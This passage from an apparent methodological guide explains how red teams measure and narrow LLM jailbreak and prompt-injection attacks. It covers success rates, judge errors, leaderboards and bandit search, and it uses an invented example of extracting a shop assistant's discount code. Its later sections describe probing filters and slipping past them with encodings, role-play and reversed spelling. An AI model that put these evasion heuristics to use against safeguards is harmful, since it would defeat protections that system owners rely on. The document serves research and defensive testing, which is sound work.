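The costs in the table are less precise than they look. They are average search costs per universal jailbreak found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one, allowing for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. This second method gives $206 for Grok in the cyber domain, while FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for the same model and domain. The order of the models did not change when the researchers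 varied their assumptions, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. They also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

The judge's errors probably make the counts too low. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful detail, and an attack had to pass on all three. When the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels for 600 replies, they found that it wrongly accepted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. If those rates held for every attack, one would have to succeed on about 98 per cent of the goals for the judge to record 75 per cent. The real error rates surely vary between attacks, but the 75 per cent threshold was probably stricter than it seems.

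Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The judge looked for specific, relevant instructions, but a model can give those and still be wrong. The number of universal jailbreaks therefore does not measure how much help a real attacker would get.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that search for a weakness by repeatedly adjusting to the target's responses. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but would have been too expensive to run at this scale. They tested the models only in chat, with fixed follow-up messages and no tools. In the announcement, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the other two against a broad set of cheap attacks, but the survey did not establish how they would do against more determined attackers.

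Survey results can also go out of date quickly. F5 Labs, which runs a separate security leaderboard where higher scores are better, gave Grok 4.5 45.20 in August 2026, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists Grok 4.7 High at 93.31. The scores may not be strictly comparable between editions, but a red team testing Grok 4.7 should not assume that it has Grok 4.5's weaknesses.

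### Plain requests as a control

Suppose the shop's assistant gives the discount code to anyone who asks. A survey would find that role-play, Morse code and flattery all work, and the team might report three weaknesses when the assistant just doesn't protect the discount code. To avoid this, a survey should include requests with the same goals but no attack technique, and judge the replies in the same way.

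Timm and colleagues put all 360 goals to each model as plain requests, ten times each, and counted a goal as answered if any of the ten replies passed the judge. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15, or about 4 per cent. Ten attempts gave each plain request a generous chance to succeed, so when an attack on Grok succeeded on 75 per cent of the goals in a domain, the attack must account for most of those successes.

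The control also showed that some refusals came from the interface rather than the model. Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every plain request before the model generated a reply. Gemini's interface blocked nearly all the biological requests but almost none of the others, which may help explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology. Claude Fable 5's result therefore applies to the deployed system and not to the model alone, as do the results for the Cohere models that garak could not fully test.

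A survey without this control can be hard to interpret. Dheekonda and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals and reported an attack success rate of 85 per cent. They combined three attack programs with four ways of disguising or framing a request, plus a version with no added disguise or framing. That version had a success rate of 80 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for Base64 and 100 per cent for both role-play and a framing that asks the model to act as if its usual rules were suspended.

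The plain requests behind the 80 per cent figure still went through an attack program. One program, for example, starts with a harmless topic and gradually escalates. Another writes many versions of a request, discards the weak ones and develops the rest. The comparison therefore suggests that some disguises added little to the attack programs, but it does not show how often Llama Scout would have complied if asked directly.

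The figures have other problems. Of the 674 attacks, the judge classed 401 (59.5 per cent) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals. The 85 per cent figure is reachable only by counting all 573 "findings", which must include 152 refusals. The same model wrote attacks and judged the results. The grid also appears to have been incomplete, because 68 goals, three programs and five versions would make 1,020 attacks. If some versions faced easier goals than others, their success rates are not comparable. The study shows how quickly an agent can run a survey, but it is weak evidence about which attack types work on Llama Scout.

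In its benchmark, MLCommons first grades a system on ordinary tests as a control, then applies widely known jailbreaks and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". MLCommons explains in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* that it uses the same criteria for both measurements.

The gap can mislead if it appears alone. A system that answers 80 per cent of harmful requests when asked plainly and 85 per cent under attack has a gap of only 5 points, because it already answered most of them without an attack. One that goes from 2 per cent to 40 per cent has a gap of 38 points but is still much safer. The gap helps a red team judge the attack, but the team also needs the plain rate to judge the system.

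Harmless requests make a good second control. If the assistant cannot give the shop's opening hours in Morse, its failure to reveal the discount code in Morse is no evidence that it can keep a secret. It may be bad at Morse, and a later version with better Morse could reveal the code.

### Finding unknown weaknesses

A survey's grid contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so a model trained to resist all of them could still be vulnerable to a new one. The grid can also miss whole parts of a system. For example, if a red team tests an online shop's assistant only through the chat window, it won't find out whether the assistant obeys an instruction in a product review.

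A survey can find new attacks by combining known techniques at random. Nobody designed the 63 random combinations that were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. This approach is useful for testing defences that developers have built against one technique at a time. A filter might recognise an encoded request and a model might refuse an invented manual, yet both might miss an encoded request inside an invented manual. However, random combinations will not find a weakness that depends on something outside the set of techniques being combined.

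Attacks that adapt to the target can go beyond a fixed list. For example, if the assistant will discuss last year's promotions, an attacking model can build its next message on that. Its training still limits what it is likely to try. The attacking model in garak was trained on old conversations and attacks that had already worked, so it may keep producing variations on those. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their survey because such attacks need many exchanges with each target.

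People are still useful for finding attacks that are not on any existing list. Inie and colleagues' interviewees rarely followed a plan. One compared the activity to "hacking at something with a machete", and many built on prompts that others had shared. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, although the time they needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. Those systems were from an earlier generation than the ones on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so this does not prove that people could break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is a reason to keep testing after a survey finds no successful attacks.

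Open-ended testing is slow, its results depend on the tester, and two testers who spend a day on different models will not produce comparable results. It therefore works best alongside the grid. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each newly found jailbreak into a reusable template, which a team could then try on the other 49 goals. The team should also retest systems that passed earlier surveys, because those surveys did not include the new attack.

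## How susceptibility to an attack type is measured

After a survey, a red team has a log of attempts, some of which the judge marked as successes. The team uses this log to calculate a success rate for each attack type. The set of rates for one target is its *susceptibility profile*, which the team uses to choose which types to pursue. The same log can yield quite different profiles, depending on what counts as one attempt, how many attempts each goal gets and how often the judge makes mistakes.

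### Three success rates from one log

Suppose the red team asks the shop's assistant for ten different secrets in Morse code, ten times each, and 10 of the 100 attempts succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) *per attempt* is 10 per cent. The ASR *per goal* is the share of goals that the team achieved at least once. If all ten successes revealed the discount code, it is 10 per cent. If each success revealed a different secret, it is 100 per cent.

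The rate per goal also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes, because further attempts can only raise it. A careful tester therefore reports the rate *within k attempts*, the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once in k tries per goal.

News coverage often mixes these rates. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* covers a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. It reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4 per cent. It also reports an average success rate of 12.7 per cent, which must have a different denominator, and that 100 per cent of the agents failed at least once.

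The definition of an attempt also varies. Gray Swan, the security company that organised the competition, runs a public red-teaming platform called the Arena. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website of test results, lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million Arena attempts (2.8 per cent), counting every user message as an attempt. Suppose a customer always gets the discount code on the twentieth message of a friendly chat. Her success rate is 5 per cent if each message counts as an attempt, but 100 per cent if each conversation does. A team that counts messages will therefore underrate gradual escalation compared with attacks that fit into one message.

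### What happens over many attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If p stays the same and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and ten attempts, that comes to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

The formula describes a single goal. Testers often have only an average over many goals, and it is tempting to use that average as p. This works only if every goal is equally hard. Compare two assistants that each protect ten secrets:

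| | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every secret has p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| One secret has p = 1, nine have p = 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Two assistants can have the same attack success rate per attempt but reveal different amounts over repeated attempts. One will eventually reveal nearly all its secrets to an attacker who keeps trying. The other reveals one secret immediately and never reveals the rest, so its owner could fix it by removing that secret from the system prompt.

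The correct method is to apply the formula to each goal separately and then average the results. When goals differ in difficulty, this always gives a lower figure than putting the average p into the formula. An attacker who learns from her failures can have a higher success rate than either figure, because her later attempts have a higher p than her first.

A person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described a related mistake, in which people regenerate the reply to a prompt 100 times, get 12 toxic outputs and call the model "12% toxic". This estimates p for only that prompt. Another prompt might produce toxic text every time or never, and generating more replies to the first prompt would not show which.

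Published results show that goals differ in difficulty. The table compares results from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection with what the formula predicts from the rate for a single attempt. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025), and the others come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, where the company reports its safety tests.

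| Model | Within 1 attempt | k | Formula's prediction | Reported rate within k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at 10 attempts but far off at 100. This is probably because attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, and further attempts go into scenarios where the model almost never fails.

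Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 contain an even clearer case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, with the model's extended thinking on and the additional safeguards off. The share of attempts that succeeded was nearly the same in coding tasks (0.56 per cent) and in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen (0.54 per cent), but the attacker broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 computer-use scenarios. If the computer-use scenarios had all been equally hard, the formula would predict about nine broken ones. All 15 or so computer-use successes came from the same scenario, which suggests a specific weakness that engineers can look for.

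The per-attempt and per-scenario rates can also rank systems differently. In the computer-use test, 7.14 per cent of attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded with thinking on and 6.21 per cent with it off, so thinking seems to have made it slightly easier to attack. But the attacker succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios with thinking on and nine with it off, which suggests that thinking made it harder to attack. With so few scenarios, both differences could be due to chance.

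The relevant success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. A fraudster who can open new chats all day cares about the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts, while someone who hides an instruction in one email to one person may get only one try. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually cannot make hundreds of attempts in the same setting, because each one increases the risk of detection. A red team deciding what to investigate further needs the results for each goal, because an attack type that works 10 per cent of the time on every goal calls for different follow-up from one that always works but only on a single secret.

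### Comparing attacks fairly

An attack can look better than its rivals only because it got more tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known example, a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly available model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when an attacker adds it to a request. Generation exploitation leaves the request alone and changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31 per cent for GCG and 89 per cent for generation exploitation.

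GCG was tested with one reply per goal. Generation exploitation was tested with 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If each reply independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 392 succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

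They then repeated the experiment with the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, drawing 49 replies for each goal under every setting. The average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20 per cent under nearly all the settings. But higher temperatures, which make a model's word choices more random, raised the share of goals that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. At high temperature, many goals became less likely to succeed on a single try, while more of the goals that had almost no chance gained a small one. Over 49 tries, many of those small chances produced a success.

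The plain-request control needs as many tries as the attack. In a 2024 study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88 per cent of goals against Llama 2 7B Chat with about 50 tries per goal, while plain requests succeeded on 31 per cent with one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same plain requests 50 tries each at high temperature and reached 83 per cent. Their judge was not identical to the original one, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the other 16 methods had scored below 60 per cent, and it is doubtful that they beat repeated plain requests.

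Reports also use the same name for different calculations. Suppose a tester tries to extract ten secrets from a model. Asking the model to play a pirate obtains secrets 1 to 3, and writing the request in Morse code obtains secrets 4 to 6. The best single technique has a success rate of 30 per cent, but an attacker who may use either technique on each secret gets 60 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers call the first figure "Top-1" and others use that name for the second.

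### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks covering how people could misuse models and how agents behave. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports how often attackers using prompt injection compromised each model "within 15 attacks". The lowest rates were 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models slightly higher. The highest was 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

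These are rates within k = 15 attempts. Anthropic defines the figure for the benchmark's first-quarter 2026 edition as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after k attempts. The tracker's changelog refers to version 2.0, which may define it differently. The two editions do not seem interchangeable, since Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0 per cent on the earlier one, a better score than any on the tracker, yet the tracker places Anthropic's models behind both Gemini models.

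If the definition did carry over, 94.3 per cent is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attacks on Nemotron succeeds, not the share of attacks that succeed. Attacks could succeed about 17 per cent of the time in every scenario, since 1 − 0.83^15 is about 0.94, or every time in 94.3 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate per attack could therefore lie anywhere between 17 and 94 per cent for Nemotron and, by the same reasoning, between 0.16 and 2.3 per cent for Argon. Nemotron's rate within 15 attacks is 41 times Argon's, but if all scenarios were equally hard, a single attack would be about 110 times as likely to work on Nemotron. Rates within k attempts compress the differences among weak models, because no rate can exceed 100 per cent.

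The number of attempts behind each figure varies across the tracker. The chemical and biological benchmarks measure the chance of a break within one attempt. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7 per cent on chemical misuse is therefore not directly comparable with Argon's figure on prompt injection, which is the chance of a break within 15 attempts.

Gray Swan also has commercial interests in the subject. It sells security services and, in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, advertises testing to AI developers who want results to cite in their own documentation. According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all of which make models of the kind it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the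 British and American government institutes that test AI helped write a paper on one of its public competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results show no obvious favouritism, since the model with the worst prompt-injection score comes from Nvidia, which developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Gray Swan. But Gray Swan sells protection against attacks, so it benefits when buyers worry about them, and the tracker now includes a version of Nemotron with "Gray Swan Cygnet" in its name. Buyers therefore have reason to want the comparison repeated by someone with no product to sell.

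### How far to trust a small sample

Suppose a model reveals the discount code in 12 of 100 attempts. The true rate is probably near 12 per cent, but another hundred attempts would give a slightly different number. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

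The textbook version takes the observed rate r from n attempts and calculates r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). For 12 out of 100, this gives 5.6 to 18.4 per cent. It works badly when successes are rare. With none at all, it gives a range from 0 to 0, as if a few failures had proved that the attack never works. The Wilson interval handles small counts better:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

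If an attack type succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is 7 to 20 per cent. If a second attack type succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts, its interval would be about 12 to 27 per cent. The two intervals overlap so much that the team would have little reason to prefer the second attack type to the first.

When all n attempts fail, the results still give an upper limit on the true success rate, p. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that would produce such a run at least 5 per cent of the time. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

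On FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, none of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rule puts the upper limit at 0.3 per cent. Because FAR.AI's parts can form more than 100 million attacks, 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same 67 parts, and it assumes that the judge would have recognised a universal jailbreak.

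A survey with only a few tries per pairing can rule out little. By the rule of three, a technique that fails 50 times could still have a success rate of about 6 per cent. The rule is too crude for five tries, but the exact calculation shows that a technique such as Morse could fail all five and still have a success rate of 45 per cent.

All of these formulas assume independent attempts, but repeated attempts at one goal are not independent evidence about other goals. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded. Treating them as 2,800 independent observations gives an interval of 0.3 to 0.9 per cent for the success rate, which is reasonable for predicting more attempts in the same 14 scenarios. For new scenarios, the relevant sample size is 14. The attacker broke one of the 14, which gives an interval of about 1 to 31 per cent for the share of scenarios broken.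 This interval still assumes that the 14 resemble the scenarios a real attacker would choose.

The choice of unit also changes the upper limit given by the rule of three. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded against Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards on. Counting attempts gives an upper limit of 0.23 per cent, and counting scenarios gives 2.3 per cent. Ten more failed attempts per scenario would halve the first limit without testing the model in any new situation.

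### Why the best result is usually too good

After a survey, the red team naturally looks at the attack type with the highest measured success rate. That rate is probably an overestimate, because the attack type may rank first partly by chance.

Suppose a team tries 20 attack types 50 times each, and every type has a true success rate of 10 per cent. Each type will get 5 successes on average, but any one type has about a 6 per cent chance of getting 9 or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.942^20, or about 70 per cent, and that type's measured success rate will be at least 18 per cent. There is also about a 50 per cent chance that the worst type will get no more than one success, a measured rate of at most 2 per cent. If both happen, the team will see at least a ninefold difference between types that are equally effective.

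Calculating a confidence interval for only the most successful attack type does not solve this problem. In about two out of five such surveys, that type gets 10 or more successes out of 50. With exactly 10, its interval is 11 to 33 per cent, which excludes the true rate. The interval has the right width for a type chosen in advance, but the team chose this one because it did well.

The team can correct for this by retesting the leading types on new goals and estimating their success rates from the new results alone. If all the types are equally effective, the winner's rate will fall back to about 10 per cent. If its true rate is 18 per cent, 200 new attempts should show it, with an interval of roughly 13 to 24 per cent. The goals need to be new because the original ones may have suited the attack. For example, a technique may have looked strong because two of the five original secrets were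 easy to express in Morse.

Researchers who use automated search to find the best attack face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish tests on the goals that researchers used to develop an attack from tests on unseen goals. Some jailbreak papers report the highest success rate among many prompt templates, measured on the same requests that the researchers used to select or improve the templates. Luck can contribute more to that rate when there are more templates.

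The way attacks are selected can also bias comparisons between target models. Gray Swan took the attacks for its earlier prompt-injection benchmark from a competition that included Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic warns that this model's results are not directly comparable with the others. People had developed attacks against it and kept the ones that worked, while the other models faced attacks developed against a different model. If a red team develops its list of techniques on one assistant and then uses that list to compare several, it will put the first assistant at the same disadvantage.

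### When the judge is wrong

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a failed attack, which is a false positive, or miss a successful one. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly accepts. The recorded rate will on average be:

t × a + f × (1 − a)

A judge's false positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of successes but mistakes 5 per cent of failures for successes. It then records 18 real successes and 49 false ones. The measured rate is 6.7 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are mistakes.

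A judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1 per cent of failed attacks as successes, independently each time, a perfectly secure model will appear to fail on 14 per cent of goals within 15 attempts and 63 per cent within 100. Low published rates within k attempts therefore require an extremely reliable judge. Anthropic's browser test uses a program to check whether the injected action took place, which is much more reliable than using a model as the judge. A program can check for actions like issuing a refund, but no such check exists for whether a paragraph gives useful advice to a criminal.

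For a susceptibility profile, the main danger is that the judge's errors differ by attack type. In this invented example, three types have exactly the same true success rate:

| Attack type | True rate | Successes the judge recognises | Failures it wrongly accepts | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, answer in plain text | 20% | 95% | 2% | 21% |
| Answer in an encoding | 20% | 40% | 2% | 10% |
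| Answer inside a story | 20% | 95% | 15% | 31% |

The judge misses many encoded answers because it cannot decode them. It also counts too many stories as successful attacks, because a character whispering a made-up code looks much like a real leak. The team would conclude that fiction works three times as well as encodings and spend its second week writing stories.

The assistant might reveal only six of the code's eight characters, and the team should decide in advance whether that counts as a success. It might also reveal one character per turn over a long chat. A judge that looks at each reply separately will miss this kind of leak, which lowers the recorded success rate for gradual escalation in particular.

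Judges vary in these ways in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that some judges mistake nonsensical or invented replies for compliance. Attacks that append strings of gibberish may produce more of those replies, and so may be wrongly counted as successful more often than attacks that use a persuasive story. Another study found that judges often mistook Claude 2.1's way of refusing for harmful compliance, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge changed which of two models appeared more susceptible to an attack. A rule-based judge gave the attack a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 per cent.

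The judge's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors distort a comparison between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The recorded success rates are nevertheless 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge makes different mistakes on each system.

If people label a sample of replies from each attack type, the team can estimate t and f for that type and correct the recorded rate. The corrected rate is (recorded rate − f) / (t − f). For the encoded answers in the table, that gives (0.096 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or 20 per cent. The sample needs to be fairly large, since a judge that accepts none of 50 labelled failures could still have a false-positive rate as high as 6 per cent by the rule of three. It is often less work to fix the judge first, for instance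 by decoding Morse replies before it reads them.

Success rates can mislead when the test requests are not clearly harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31 to 52 per cent succeeded when asked plainly. They also reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in the category of political activities, at over 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Even a perfect judge of compliance would have produced a misleading result, because complying with most of these requests was not a clear failure. Models may have appeared weakest on politics only because the political requests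 were the mildest.

### The dispute over rankings

Because measuring attack success rates is error-prone, some researchers prefer not to rank models by them. Derczynski and colleagues reject benchmarks because fixed tests miss unknown weaknesses and become outdated, though they also report success rates.

Publishers of leaderboards aim to help companies choose a model for an agent, because the developers' own figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat listed what four developers had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 in one, using known attacks. Meta had used a benchmark of 97 tasks, and Google had published no such test for its Gemini 3 models. Kolter argues that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves need comparable figures most, since they have to know what protection the model has by default. He also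 hopes that public comparison will start a "race to the top".

Regulators have a slightly different reason to compare models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that attackers can choose among models, so one company's strong safeguards achieve little if another company's model will answer the same request. Testing one model at a time doesn't reveal this problem. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard listing attacks that a frontier model should withstand.

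Organizations that publish susceptibility scores acknowledge that these scores have limits. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk presenting Gray Swan's Arena, Zou says static benchmarks create a false sense of security. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, values competitions partly because models are becoming more robust to known static attacks, which makes benchmarking harder. Amy Chang, head of AI threat research at Cisco, told Help Net Security that single-turn scores describe scenarios attackers don't use, and Cisco's own multi-turn tests ranked models differently from its single-turn tests. FAR.AI says meeting its standard does not make a model secure, but failing it means publicly documented techniques can break the model.

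That asymmetry is the most defensible basis for a public ranking. A confirmed failure shows that the system can fail, however the testers chose their attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming, as an "existence proof", from their criticism. A low success rate is much weaker evidence of resistance, because it depends on the attacks, the number of tries and the judge. The objection of Derczynski and colleagues therefore applies most strongly at the top of a leaderboard, where models differ in how rarely a particular set of attacks succeeds.

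If each scenario counted as one independent test, about ten scenarios per model would be enough to distinguish the tracker's rates of 2.3 and 94.3 per cent, but reliably distinguishing 2.3 from 2.5 per cent would take roughly 90,000 per model. The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon is too small to justify choosing one over the other, but a buyer who plans to run Nemotron without further safeguards has good reason to reconsider.

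Gray Swan tries to prevent its tests from becoming outdated by keeping the test items private and collecting new attacks through competitions. This partly helps, since developers cannot train on the private items. But the company also offers developers a continuous supply of attack findings for training. A customer may therefore have trained its model on attacks that resemble the private ones, and the model would then do better on the benchmark than against an attacker who uses different methods. Publishing which developers had bought such data, and when, would let readers take this into account when reading the scores.

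## How the set of attacks is narrowed

After its first week, the red team testing the shop's assistant has a susceptibility profile. Suppose role-play obtained the discount code in 6 of 20 attempts, encodings in 3 of 20, and persuasion in none of 20. Persuasion may still work, because 20 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to 14 per cent. If the team spends its second week only on role-play, which has the best record, it won't find out whether persuasion works.

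### Exploring and exploiting

A red team can use each new attempt on an attack type that has already worked (*exploitation*) or on one it has barely tested (*exploration*). Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and, with each coin, learns only about the machine she plays. For a red team, each machine, or "arm", is an attack type, and a payout is a successful attack.

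One well-known strategy scores each attack type by its success rate so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of attempts and n is the number using that attack type. The next attempt uses the attack type with the highest score. Suppose role-play has succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts and persuasion in 0 of 20. Role-play scores 0.30 + 0.23 = 0.53 and persuasion scores 0 + 0.73 = 0.73, so the next attempt uses persuasion. If persuasion keeps failing, its bonus shrinks and role-play soon has the higher score again.

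The right balance depends on the team's goal. *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2021), a paper on tuning statistical algorithms, distinguishes methods for identifying the best arm from methods for maximizing total reward. A team that has to report the most effective attack type needs to identify the best arm, while a team collecting successful attacks as training data needs to maximize total reward, because it wants as many attacks as possible. Most system owners want a list of the different flaws in their system, and a method built for either of the other goals can work poorly for that.

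*Red-Bandit* (2025) describes a system that uses a bandit algorithm to choose among attack styles. The system outperformed a rival method when the query budget allowed enough exploration to find the best style. Its choices also help identify the target's weaknesses, because the target probably handles a style badly if the algorithm keeps returning to it.

Skipping exploration and reusing the last target's results is risky, because the strategy that works best on one model may do worse on another. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack system built for a competition on AI coding assistants. Two of its strategies start from a harmless question and escalate over five messages, one towards malicious code and the other towards dangerous explanations of security topics. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the explanation strategy had a success rate of 85 per cent and the coding strategy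 57.5 per cent. Against Amazon Nova Pro, the coding strategy did better, with 77.5 per cent to the explanation strategy's 44.5. Different judges scored code and explanations, which may distort the gap on each model but does not easily explain the reversal.

### Narrowing by hand

People usually read the transcripts, including those of failed attacks, and look for near-misses rather than calculating bonuses. If the assistant refuses to give the code but confirms that it has eight characters, it may be protecting only the code itself. If a reply starts normally and then disappears, an output filter probably removed it after the model had complied. An instant error message suggests an input filter, and rewording the request may get past it.

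A near-miss suggests a hypothesis, and the team tests it by changing one element at a time. Suppose the assistant, playing a telegraph operator, sends six of the code's eight characters correctly in Morse. The team suspects that the output filter cannot read Morse and that the model simply made two mistakes. These invented results would support that:

| Attempt | Full code obtained |
|---|---|
| Telegraph operator, Morse | 4 of 20 |
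| No role, Morse | 5 of 20 |
| Telegraph operator, plain text | 0 of 20 |
| No role, code spelled backwards | 12 of 20 |

The role made no clear difference, but the attack failed without a disguise. Spelling the code backwards worked more often than Morse, as the team would expect if the filter misses both and the model makes fewer mistakes with backwards spelling.

Software can do the repetitive part of this work. In the commercial system that Dheekonda and colleagues describe, the operator can tell the agent to add personas or concentrate on areas with partial failures, and the agent builds the next batch of attacks. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes programs that generate attacks for people to filter, either by selecting the relevant ones or by removing those unlikely to succeed. Filtering saves queries, but it also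 removes any attack that would have worked for a reason nobody expected.

### Successive halving

*Successive halving* replaces the team's hunches with a fixed schedule. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), which credits the algorithm to Karnin and colleagues (2013), describes it simply: divide the budget evenly among the arms, discard the worse half, and repeat until one is left. With a total budget of B trials, each arm in a round gets

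B / (number of arms left × number of rounds)

trials, rounded down. For 32 attack types and 3,200 trials there are five rounds of 640 trials each.

| Round | Types left | Trials per type in this round | Trials per type so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 140 |
| 4 | 4 | 160 | 300 |
| 5 | 2 | 320 | 620 |

Dividing the same budget equally would give every attack type 100 trials. The two finalists get 620 each because the algorithm runs few trials on types that look weak early. If the finalists' true success rates were 20 and 26 per cent, the better one would have the higher measured rate about 84 per cent of the time with 100 trials each, and more than 99 per cent of the time with 620.

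The early rounds give only rough estimates of success rates, but a strong attack type usually stays in the set. If most types succeed in 10 per cent of attempts, a typical one will succeed twice in its first 20 trials. A type with a true rate of 30 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding two times or fewer.

A team that doesn't know how many trials it needs can run the whole procedure with a small number, then double that number and start again. According to the 2015 paper, this takes at most twice as many trials as the team would have used had it known the right number in advance. A team that wants several leads can also stop after the fourth round, when four types have had 300 trials each. It should still retest the leaders on new goals, because the algorithm selected them partly on lucky results.

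Always dropping half of the attack types makes the number of attempts predictable, but it can discard types that work well. If 20 of the 32 types work well, the first round drops at least four of them. FAR.AI's staged survey avoided this by keeping every attack that passed a threshold, but this meant that the number of attempts needed in later stages couldn't be known in advance.

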